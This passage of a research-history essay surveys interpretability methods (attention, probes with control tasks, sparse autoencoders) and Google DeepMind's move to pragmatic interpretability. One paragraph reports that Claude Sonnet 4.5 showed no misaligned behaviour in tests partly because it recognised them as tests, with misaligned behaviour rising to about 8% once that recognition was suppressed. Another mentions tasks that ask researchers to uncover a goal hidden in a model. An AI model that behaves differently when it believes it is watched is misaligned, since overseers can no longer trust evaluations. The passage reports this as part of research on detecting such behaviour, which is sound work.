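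Researchers never agreed on how to fix attention as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed using saliency methods instead, because they were designed to find the most important input words and attention was not. Saliency methods were older, and some had failed on random networks two years earlier. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. They still concluded, from experiments on people's trust and reliance, that attention could not serve as an explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

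This history departs from the sequence at the second step. The two sides disagreed about what an explanation should do, so no test could settle whether attention had failed. Mechanistic work has since used attention weights more narrowly. Wang and colleagues used them to describe where a head in the IOI circuit reads from, and used path patching to show that the head mattered.

### Probes and their controls

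A probe with high accuracy could mean that a model represents a property, or that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the second possibility. Their probes read activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined

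selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't improve selectivity here. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units improved it greatly and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Considering selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4).

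*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the repair on a new probe, which uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another experiment in the paper pointed the opposite way, and the paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt, since they imply that the same linear probe scored about 71% on random labels with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that some layers make words easier to memorise.

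Control tasks are nevertheless still used. Barez and colleagues present them as the remedy for overly powerful probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will work. Patching in earlier states works more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, and the average margin in area under the curve was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

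A network can also contain information that it doesn't use, a problem that control tasks don't address. Geiger and colleagues had demonstrated this with activation swaps. Amnesic probing, proposed in 2021, removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction, as a probe does, but tests it by patching.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other methods in the MIB track for individual variables. In one test, they looked for the part of Gemma-2 2B's activation that holds its answer to an easy science question, swapped that part between prompts, and counted how often the output changed as predicted. Averaged over layers, DAS succeeded 88% of the time, while swapping the whole activation succeeded 63% of the time.

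But Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Probing therefore fits the sequence twice, and the second repair introduced a new failure.

### Sparse autoencoders

After SAEs became popular in 2023, researchers proposed many new versions. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features active for each input, BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. These versions reconstructed activations better with the same number of active features. However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may poorly predict performance on tasks people care about, in which case the new versions addressed the wrong problem.

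Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the 2018 saliency test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. When each token instead received a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

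A random network still responds consistently to each token, so an SAE can find features for single tokens, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random models did not. The scores didn't reflect this difference, so their result shows a failure of the score and doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. In a 2023 study of one-layer transformers, the scores had differed between trained and random models. The gap narrowed in larger models, so the early check at small scale was falsely reassuring.

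*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested several sparse autoencoder architectures on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and three other architectures recovered 7% to 9%. The choice of architecture can clearly affect how many directions are recovered, although real models may not pack features this tightly.

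They also compared normal SAEs on language models with versions in which they restricted part of the SAE to random values:

| Test | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the restricted SAEs were less random than this suggests. In one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which leaves room for a component of length up to 0.6 in a direction chosen by training. The reconstruction figure seems to come from this version. The results still show that passing these tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

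Practical tasks gave more direct evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each question, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test result. SAE probes also brought no average gain when data were scarce or the two answers were unbalanced, and a direct comparison showed no benefit with mislabelled data. When the test text was changed, for example by translating it, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes.

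MIB found a similar result. On the science questions, choosing SAE features led to the predicted output 70% of the time, compared with 82% for choosing among the activation's ordinary coordinates. The gap was smaller for facts about cities and almost absent for arithmetic in Gemma-2. These coordinates are not neurons in the usual sense, so the result only indirectly supports the return to neurons in late 2026.

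### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests of a kind not seen in training, so they gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In December, their team announced a wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it could measure success on a concrete safety task. Nanda (2025) also presented this change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

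Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. SAE reconstructions still contain large errors, and self-repair makes it hard to get clean information from interventions. The team had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction without knowing how low the error needed to be. It learned more from testing its prediction that SAE probes would generalise better to new data, which turned out to be mostly false.

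The post's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting one direction from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better than this method.

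Under the new strategy, the team starts with prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and turns to complicated methods only if these fail. This brings back linear probes, which had faced serious criticism six years earlier. The team has only partly abandoned SAEs, which it still considers powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and it describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. This was also one team's decision, and Korznikov and colleagues were still proposing better checks for SAEs in 2026.

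One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that asking for a planned route to impact within ten years steers people away from basic science, since Newton and Darwin could not have given one. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to pursue it, but thinks too many already prefer it. Another commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 research agenda, objected from the opposite side and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

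*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, makes a narrower objection, that the new strategy may select for whatever scores well and lose the work that produces understanding. The strategy compares methods that look inside a model with methods that don't, and looking inside takes extra effort. The team answers that a task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to uncover a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. Such a test works when somebody knows the answer in advance, which is rarely true of ordinary models.

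### Progress or rediscovery

Only probing fits the whole sequence. One reading of the record is that researchers replace their methods but keep their old tests and add new ones. Heap and colleagues took their test from the saliency literature, and researchers still use control tasks after seven years. Mueller and colleagues see the clear differences between methods on MIB as evidence of real progress. Criticism has also come faster. Jain and Wallace's paper appeared about five years after attention was introduced, control tasks three years after early probing studies, and Heap and colleagues' results less than two years after the rise of SAEs. But three intervals are weak evidence of a trend, and the field now has many more people to run tests.

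Researchers also ran into failures that were already known. Integrated gradients offered a remedy for flat gradients in 2017, and the rules behind RelP date from 2015, yet AtP's first users started with a single ordinary gradient in 2022. That was a reasonable first filter, but they could have looked for saturated attention from the start if lessons passed easily between research communities. Researchers seem to build on what they learn about one method but to be slow to apply it to the next.

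*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes closest among published work to claiming a general pattern. It lists plausible-looking results from random networks for saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuits and causal abstraction. This supports the idea that the failure recurs across methods, but the paper doesn't trace whether a repair followed each failure or whether anyone tested the repair. The four-step sequence remains an inference from the histories of a few methods.

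Those histories are also a biased sample. All four methods are famous partly because someone published a striking criticism of them, so the second step was almost certain to appear. The sample omits methods that worked without controversy and methods that people quietly stopped using. A fairer test would take every interpretability method proposed in a given year and record which ones researchers tested, repaired or dropped.
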